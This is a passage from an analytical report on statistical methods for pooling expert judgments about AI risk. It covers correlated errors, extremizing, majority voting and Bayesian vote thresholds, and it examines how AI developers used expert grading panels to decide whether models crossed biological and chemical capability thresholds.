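Correlated errors limit how much an analyst can learn from a larger panel. Suppose n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r. If each expert's error has variance s², the error of their average has variance

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m independent experts, it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

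m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Panel size | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 68 | 68 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 68 experts is about as accurate as the average of 3.2 independent ones, and no panel can match more than 3.3. Adding experts averages out the errors peculiar to each one but doesn't reduce the error they share. If each expert is typically wrong by a factor of ten, that shared error is about a factor of 3.5.

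Whom the analyst adds to a panel therefore matters more than how many people she adds. If a panel has nine experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, adding a tenth from the same background raises the effective number of independent experts from 2.65 to 2.70. Adding an equally accurate expert whose errors are unrelated to the others' could raise it to 3.65. To get the full benefit, the analyst would have to give the new expert about 27% of the weight instead of 10%.

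The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many experts a simulated panel counts as. Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. If these gaps are proportional to standard deviations, about three-quarters of the variance comes from the choice of model, and five personas count as 1.25 experts. After feedback, the gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points, so the five personas count as 1.01 experts.

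Even that is generous, because it ignores errors that both models share. An analyst who includes simulated experts on a human panel should give all the personas on one model a combined weight no greater than a single expert's. She also shouldn't treat agreement between the simulated and human experts as strong confirmation, since the models learned from much of the same literature.

### The illustrative panel with shared errors

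The effective number of experts can replace the actual number in the basic Bayesian model. As before, the regulator's prior is centred on 0.1% and each expert is typically wrong by a factor of ten.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of experts | Median risk | Mean risk | Chance that the risk is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.26% | 0.41% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.22% | 0.49% | 12% |
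| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.21% | 0.54% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.18% | 0.62% | 14% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the prior's share of the weight rises from 17% to 37.5%, which pulls the median down towards 0.1%. But the regulator has also learned less from the panel, so her 90% range widens from 0.06–1.2% to 0.02–2.1%, which raises the mean. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss rises from $4.1 billion to $5.4 billion a year, so safeguards costing $5 billion would become worth buying.

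The table may still understate the problem. The regulator based the size of the experts' errors on how much they disagreed, but an error that all five share doesn't make them disagree, however large it is. If the visible spread of a factor of ten reflects only their separate errors, and the shared error is just as large, the median falls to 0.17% and the mean rises to 0.67%.

### When the average is too timid

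When experts hold separate evidence, the correct combined estimate can be more extreme than any of their own, as the product formula showed. If two experts each raised their estimate of the yearly risk from 0.1% to 1% after seeing different warnings, the formula gives about 9%. If they saw the same warning, the combined estimate should be 1%.

Extremizing makes a similar correction by pushing the experts' average towards 0 or 1. Satopää and colleagues, whose 2014 study favoured the logarithmic pool, raised the pool's odds to a power a:

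Extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a

If *a* is 2, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 84% and one of 30% becomes 16%. An analyst can estimate *a* from past questions with known outcomes, but a panel on AI hazards has no such questions.

There is a worse problem for rare events. The formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it would lower the two experts' 1% to 0.01%, although both had seen evidence that raised the risk. It would be better to push the pool away from the probability that the experts started with:

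New log-odds = starting log-odds + a × (pooled log-odds − starting log-odds)

In a simple model where the experts' evidence is equally strong and follows a bell curve, the right value of a is the effective number of experts, with r now measuring how much their evidence overlaps. For the illustrative panel, starting from 0.1%, the choice makes an enormous difference:

| Overlap in evidence (r) | a | Pushed away from 50% | Pushed away from 0.1% |
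|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.007% | 0.69% |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 0.0002% | 1.4% |
| 0 | 5 | Below one in a trillion | 25% |

The last column reaches the 1% action level once the overlap falls below about 0.38. The decision therefore depends uncomfortably on the overlap, which nobody can measure directly.

A later paper by Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2016), ties the size of the push to how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll instead ask each person to predict the average of the other people's estimates, then move the group's average away from those predictions.

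The forecaster in the reciprocal-scoring example had an honest estimate of 0.95%, based on a survey estimate of 0.3% that everyone had read and her own evidence, which pointed to 3%. If five experts were in her position, each with separate private evidence, their average would give the survey half the weight, even though it is only one of six equally good sources. Giving it a sixth of the weight would raise the answer to 2.0%.

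Each expert knows that the others have read the survey but doesn't know what other information they have, so she predicts that their average will be closer to 0.3% than her own estimate is. On these assumptions, she predicts 0.53%. The actual average is 1.8 times her prediction, and multiplying that average by 1.8 gives 1.7%, which is most of the way to the right answer. The method doesn't need past outcomes, but it does need experts who can predict their colleagues' answers well, because errors in those predictions would change the result.

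### Telling shared evidence from separate evidence

An analyst can't calculate r for AI catastrophes from past errors, but she can ask the experts to list their most important sources and say what they would have believed without them. If each expert relies on five equally important sources, and any two experts share two of them, 0.4 is a reasonable first guess at r. Five experts would then count as 1.9 independent experts. The true correlation is probably higher, because experts are unlikely to list assumptions that everyone in their field takes for granted.

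She could also test how much a briefing changes estimates by giving it to only a random half of the panel at first. If the experts who see a baseline of 25% give much higher estimates than those who don't, the baseline is a shared source of error. This test is easier to run with simulated experts. Lorenz and Fritz added recent observations to the briefing for a panel on melting ice sheets, and GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. An analyst could also use the 73 hidden benchmark scores to measure how often two models make the same errors, though only on that kind of question.

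An organiser can reduce the overlap in experts' information by recruiting people with different sources of evidence. A panel could include someone who investigates real attacks, someone who insures companies against them and someone who has tested the model in private, rather than nine people who all follow the same benchmarks. Experts with separate evidence are more useful, but the analyst must then find out what each of them knows, because averaging their estimates could lose much of that information.

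Estimates made before the discussion help distinguish the two cases. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* collects private estimates first but pools those made after discussion, so an analyst who follows it should keep and publish both sets. Lorenz and Fritz likewise recommend judging a simulated panel's uncertainty by its first-round spread and by the disagreement between models, because feedback makes the final answers look too similar.

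How experts' estimates move after they share information can indicate whether they had separate evidence. Suppose two experts both put a risk at 1%, explain their evidence to each other, and both go up to 9%. They probably had separate evidence. If they find that they relied on the same report, they should stay at 1%. When experts start far apart and meet in the middle, you can tell only from their reasons whether they corrected random errors or just conformed.

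She shouldn't extremize the later estimates if the experts have already combined their evidence in the discussion, since that would count the evidence twice. If she can't establish that their evidence was separate, it is safer not to extremize, and to report how the answer would change if the evidence were separate.

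## Combining yes-or-no verdicts on AI models

A panel can also vote yes or no on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the developer adds safeguards if enough experts vote yes. Voting avoids having to choose a type of average, but someone still has to decide how many yes votes are enough. In the decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026, company officials made the final call, and experts supplied grades and test results instead of votes.

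### How developers reached their verdicts

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it hadn't determined that the model had reached the capability threshold that requires them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (2025) explains that its policy also required the safeguards for any model it had not yet found to be far enough below the threshold. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

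A reader of the forum essay *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about the difference between treating a model as if it had reached a level and finding that it has. A developer can decide to treat a model this way without believing that it has reached the level. For example, a developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous can sensibly add safeguards while believing that it is probably safe.

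That summer, OpenAI similarly treated *ChatGPT agent* (2025) and *GPT-5* (2025) as "High" for biological and chemical risk, though their system cards report no definitive evidence that either had reached that level. It did so for GPT-5 mainly to prepare the organisation for more capable versions. SecureBio, an outside testing group, had found GPT-5 about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI released before it treated any model as High. The different verdicts on the two models therefore seem to reflect a change in caution more than a difference in ability.

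OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, recommended the High level for GPT-5. The system card's account of the decision doesn't say whether the group was unanimous. The card describes tests by many outside specialists, but no vote among them on whether GPT-5 met the threshold.

Anthropic's 2026 cards say more about individual experts. For the April card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists work through attack scenarios with the model and grade its uplift from 0 to 4. A grade of 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 that it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 that it offers rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two later cards used similar exercises:

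| Model | Experts | Grades for uplift | Verdict on novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | More than a dozen | Median 2; two biologists gave 3 | Not crossed |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Number not given with the grades | Chemists mostly near 3; two biologists at 3 or above | Not crossed, but "much less clear" |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Three chemists; number of biologists not given with the grades | Chemists 3, 3 and 0; biologists' median 2 | Not crossed |

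No expert gave any of the three models a 4. Anthropic gave all three the safeguards for its lower threshold, which covers known weapons, while saying it was hard to be confident whether each model had crossed that threshold.

The published splits are incomplete. In April, Anthropic reported the median and the two highest grades but not how many of the other experts gave 0, 1 or 2. In September, it charted the individual grades, but *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* could still say only that the exercises might have involved fewer than ten experts. The full split matters because a median or an average can hide disagreement. The chemists' median grade is 3, even though one of them found the model useless, and their average is 2, a grade none of them gave.

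Anthropic said in April that it would treat a median grade of 2 or more as a meaningful signal that a model had reached the known-weapons threshold. For the novel-weapons threshold, the signal was a grade of 4 from at least a third of the experts, with a minimum of three. The median rule works much like a majority vote, because the median reaches 2 only if about half the panel gives at least that grade. A minority of the panel can meet the novel-weapons rule. In a separate trial with ten biologists, a single plan would have counted as notable if graders found it credible, heavily dependent on the model's help and distinguishable from the results with earlier models.

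None of these signals is decisive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews the findings and makes the final determination, and can also weigh evidence that the grades don't capture. In June, Anthropic reported that two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 had beaten all three teams that included specialists on a plant disease task. The company called this the strongest sign from any single test that the model might have crossed the novel-weapons threshold. It decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but still restricted access to some of the model's biological abilities.

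Righetti's proposed threshold for AI-assisted bioterrorism requires both a rise in the number of science graduates who can make a virus and an expert panel's judgment that AI helps create "satisfactory" attack plans. If the panelists disagree and a majority decides, the threshold is only as reliable as the majority's judgment.

### When is a majority likely to be right?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a majority can be more accurate than its members. If each of n judges has an independent probability p of being right, then

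P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

summed over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. Suppose there are seven judges and each is right 70% of the time. The chances that exactly four, five, six or seven are right are 22.7%, 31.8%, 24.7% and 8.2%, so a majority is right 87% of the time. With 21 such judges, the figure is 97%.

If judges are usually wrong, the theorem implies that adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a seven-judge panel is right 29% of the time. This can happen with real experts. Most forecasters, for example, expected AI to match the best virologists on the virology troubleshooting test much later than it did, so a majority vote on whether it would do so by 2026 would have given the wrong answer.

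The judges' errors must also be independent, which isn't a safe assumption when they rely on the same sources. The judges must also interpret the threshold the same way.

A judge can be right about 70% of all models and still miss every dangerous one. If one model in ten crosses a threshold, a judge who says no to every model is right 90% of the time. A panel of such judges would do no better. The calculation is useful for safety only if the judges are reasonably accurate both on models that have crossed the threshold and on models that haven't.

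### How many yes votes should be enough?

The right number of votes depends on how likely a model was to have crossed the threshold before anyone voted, and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose one model in ten crosses it. Seven independent judges each say yes to 70% of the models that have crossed and 30% of those that haven't. By Bayes' rule, each yes vote multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each no vote divides them by 7/3, so after k yes votes

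Odds that the model has crossed = 1/9 × (7/3)ᵏ × (3/7)⁷⁻ᵏ

The developer should add safeguards if leaving them off has the higher expected cost:

Probability crossed × cost of a miss > probability not crossed × cost of a false alarm

Dividing both sides by the probability that the model hasn't crossed and by the cost of a miss shows that the developer should act if the odds that the model has crossed are greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.

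| Yes votes out of 7 | Chance that the model has crossed | Add safeguards if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9% | 114 false alarms |
| 3 | 4.5% | 21 false alarms |
| 4 | 21% | 3.9 false alarms |
| 5 | 59% | 0.7 false alarms |
| 6 | 88% | 0.13 false alarms |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer needs five yes votes. A four-to-three majority isn't enough, because it only raises the chance that the model is above the threshold from 10% to 21%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, three yes votes are enough, even though the model is then about 95% likely to be below the threshold.

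The cautious rule leads to more unnecessary safeguards. Among 100 models, ten of them dangerous, a developer who requires five votes would miss 3.5 dangerous models on average and put unnecessary safeguards on 2.6 safe ones. With a three-vote rule, the developer would miss only 0.3 dangerous models but put unnecessary safeguards on 32 safe ones.

The number of yes votes needed also depends on the prior. If half of all models crossed the threshold, four votes would be enough when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and two would be enough if a miss were 50 times as bad. All these counts are valid only if the judges' errors are independent. If the seven judges always voted the same way, a unanimous yes would count as only one vote, and the chance that the model crossed the threshold would be 21% rather than the 98% implied by seven independent votes.

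A 4 is a demanding grade, so Anthropic's one-third rule may be less cautious than it looks, even though it lets a minority decide. On a panel of 13, five experts must give a 4 to raise the alarm. Suppose an expert would give a 4 to 40% of models that have crossed the novel-weapons threshold and to 5% of those that haven't. These rates are invented, but they fit the idea that experts rarely give the top grade by mistake. Each 4 would then multiply the odds that a model has crossed the threshold by eight, while each lower grade would divide them by only 1.6.

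If the prior probability that a model has crossed the danger threshold is 10%, four experts giving it a 4 would raise that probability to 88%. If a miss were 50 times as bad as a false alarm, two such ratings would be enough to justify safeguards. A rule that lets a minority of the panel trigger safeguards can therefore be less cautious than it looks, although Anthropic's officer can act before five experts have given a 4.

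The judges also need to know whether they are voting on what is true or on what the developer should do. Suppose they vote yes whenever they can't rule out danger. They might then vote yes on 95% of the models that have crossed and 60% of those that haven't. A developer who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should then require six yes votes out of seven. If it kept the three-vote rule, it would account for the harm of a miss twice, once in the votes and once in the rule, and would put safeguards on 90% of safe models.

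It seems better to ask the judges what they believe and let the developer or regulator allow for the costs.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

To set the number of votes this way, an analyst needs the judges' error rates, but she has no answer key. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene showed how to estimate error rates without one in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). In their example, five anaesthetists had assessed whether 45 patients were fit for a general anaesthetic. Nobody knew the correct assessments, but the pattern of agreement among the anaesthetists gave some evidence of who was reliable.

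A simple case shows why. Suppose judges i and j are right with probabilities aᵢ and aⱼ, whatever the true answer is, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they agree if both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)

Rearranging this gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement, so the analyst has to assume that the judges are right more often than wrong.)

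Dawid and Skene's method also allows a judge to be better at recognising one answer than another. For yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

1. Treat the majority's answer to each case as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate how often each judge says yes when the answer is yes, and how often when it is no.
3. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each case is really a yes.
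4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Judges who often disagree with reliable colleagues lose influence, and the others gain it. With hundreds of cases, this can work well.

Verdicts on five AI models are far too little data for estimating the judges' accuracy. Suppose three judges all agree on three of the models, judge 1 is outvoted on the fourth and judge 3 on the fifth. The agreement formula then gives judge 2 an accuracy of 117%, which is impossible. Dawid and Skene's procedure would avoid that, but it would set judge 2's accuracy to 100% after the first round and keep it there, even though judge 2 may have sided with the majority all five times by luck.

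Even if the correct answers were known, we would learn little about a judge's accuracy from five models. If she is right 70% of the time, her score on five models would typically be off by about 20 percentage points. Reducing that error to five points would take about 100 models.

Some of the numbers the analyst needs may not be in the data. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had all stayed below the novel-weapons threshold. If those verdicts are right, the analyst can't use these models to estimate how often a judge would miss a model that had crossed it. The verdicts also don't all use the same threshold, because Anthropic rewrote it in May. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi calls the new version strictly harder to pass.

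Anthropic also says it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place. This saves work on that release but leaves a less detailed record of the judges' reasoning on the cases closest to the threshold.

An analyst could get more cases by having the panel judge something smaller than a whole model, such as a single plan. In Anthropic's April trial, several outside experts graded each of the biologists' plans. If a panel graded 100 such plans, some written with AI and some without, the analyst could estimate how often each judge disagreed with the rest about which plans were workable. But judging plans is only part of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. And if most of the judges made the same mistake, this method would lead the analyst to rate them as accurate and the judges who were right as inaccurate.

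### When majorities contradict each other

Many thresholds have more than one condition. Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, for example, requires a model to give significant help with both making a weapon and deploying it. Suppose three judges vote on each condition:

| Judge | Helps make a weapon? | Helps deploy it? | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
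| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, a majority of judges says the model meets it, but a majority also says the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Every judge is consistent and has understood the question. The developer could publish either verdict and truthfully say most of the panel supported it.

The opposite contradiction can also occur. According to the threshold wording reproduced by Anterola and colleagues, a model can reach OpenAI's High level for cyber risk by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws. Suppose one judge thinks a model does only the first, another thinks it does only the second, and a third thinks it does neither. Two of the three judges then say the model has reached High, even though a majority rejects each reason for saying so.

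Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting procedure can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions and treats all judges alike and all propositions alike. A developer therefore has to choose whether to count the votes on the conditions or the votes on the conclusion.

When a threshold requires every condition to be met, voting on each condition separately instead of on the conclusion makes misses less likely but false alarms more likely. Suppose there are two conditions, and each of three judges has an independent 70% chance of being right about each one. If the model meets both, voting on the conditions gives the correct verdict 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the conclusion. If the model meets only one, voting on the conditions produces a false alarm 17% of the time, compared with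 11%. Voting on the conditions is therefore better for such a threshold when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

Voting on the conditions also lets specialists answer only the part they know. But the developer must choose the procedure before the votes come in, or it could pick whichever result it preferred.

Using probabilities reduces the contradiction but doesn't remove it. Suppose each judge gives 90% where the table has a yes and 20% where it has a no, and treats the two conditions as independent. Multiplying each judge's probabilities gives 81%, 18% and 18%, for an average of 39%. Averaging the judges' answers first gives 67% for each condition, and multiplying those averages gives 44%. The two results differ by about five percentage points instead of giving opposite verdicts, although the difference could still matter if the action level lay between them.

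### Votes or probabilities?

With an odd number of experts, a majority vote on whether the risk reaches the action level always gives the same verdict as the median, so choosing to vote means choosing the median over the mean. If the five experts on the illustrative panel voted on whether the yearly risk is at least 1%, two would vote yes and three no, and the developer could go ahead without stronger safeguards. The median of 0.3% gives the same verdict, while the linear pool of 2.28% gives the opposite one.

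Other vote counts correspond to other positions in the ranking. If two yes votes out of five are enough, the vote is equivalent to comparing the second-highest estimate with the action level. On the illustrative panel, that estimate is D's 1%, so the developer would have to act. A regulator who wants more caution than a majority vote offers can therefore require fewer votes, without adopting a linear pool that a single extreme estimate can dominate.

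A vote also discards how sure each judge is. Suppose four judges out of seven give a 45% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the other three give 95%. The vote is four to three that it hasn't, but the average probability is 66%. If four judges instead say 51% and three say 1%, the vote is four to three that it has, but the average is only 30%.

Asking for probabilities can record views that a yes-or-no vote would miss. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, only one said it already could, but four others gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three more months of work on the tools around it. People can still misunderstand the question when asked for probabilities. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would have fallen if it had held a conversation to clarify the question, as they had with the previous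 model.

Still, there is a good case for a simple vote. It is quick, which matters when a company releases several models a year and may have only days between the last test and the launch. The judges don't need training in probability, and nobody has to choose a pooling formula. An extreme opinion counts as only one vote, whereas one judge on a panel of seven can raise a linear pool by up to 14 percentage points by saying 100%.

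A vote also makes responsibility clearer. If the judges sign their votes, the public can see who thought a model was safe to release and ask them to explain why. No single judge is responsible for a pooled estimate of 0.6%. But signed votes put pressure on judges who depend on the developer for work, so an outside body may need to appoint and pay them.

The argument about false precision is only partly right. The evidence on biological risk is thin, and an expert who can say only that a model seems more dangerous than the last one may have no basis for choosing between 0.1% and 1%. It makes sense not to ask her for a precise probability. But voting rules also depend on numbers. The three-out-of-seven rule rests on a prior, two error rates and the relative harm of the two kinds of error, and a developer who adopts a majority rule without stating these is still assuming some values for them.

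A developer could collect both probabilities and votes. Each judge would first privately write down a probability for each condition, or a range if she can't give a single number. She would then vote on whether the model has crossed the threshold, choosing "crossed", "not crossed" or "can't rule it out". The third option matters because Anthropic took that position on Opus 4, and a two-way ballot would have forced judges who shared it to claim more certainty than they had.

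The developer would announce in advance how many votes of each kind trigger safeguards, and publish the counts and the probabilities afterwards. An official could overrule the panel, but would have to explain why in public. If four judges say "not crossed" and three say "can't rule it out", an official who releases the model without safeguards should at least have to say how much worse she thinks a miss would be than a false alarm.
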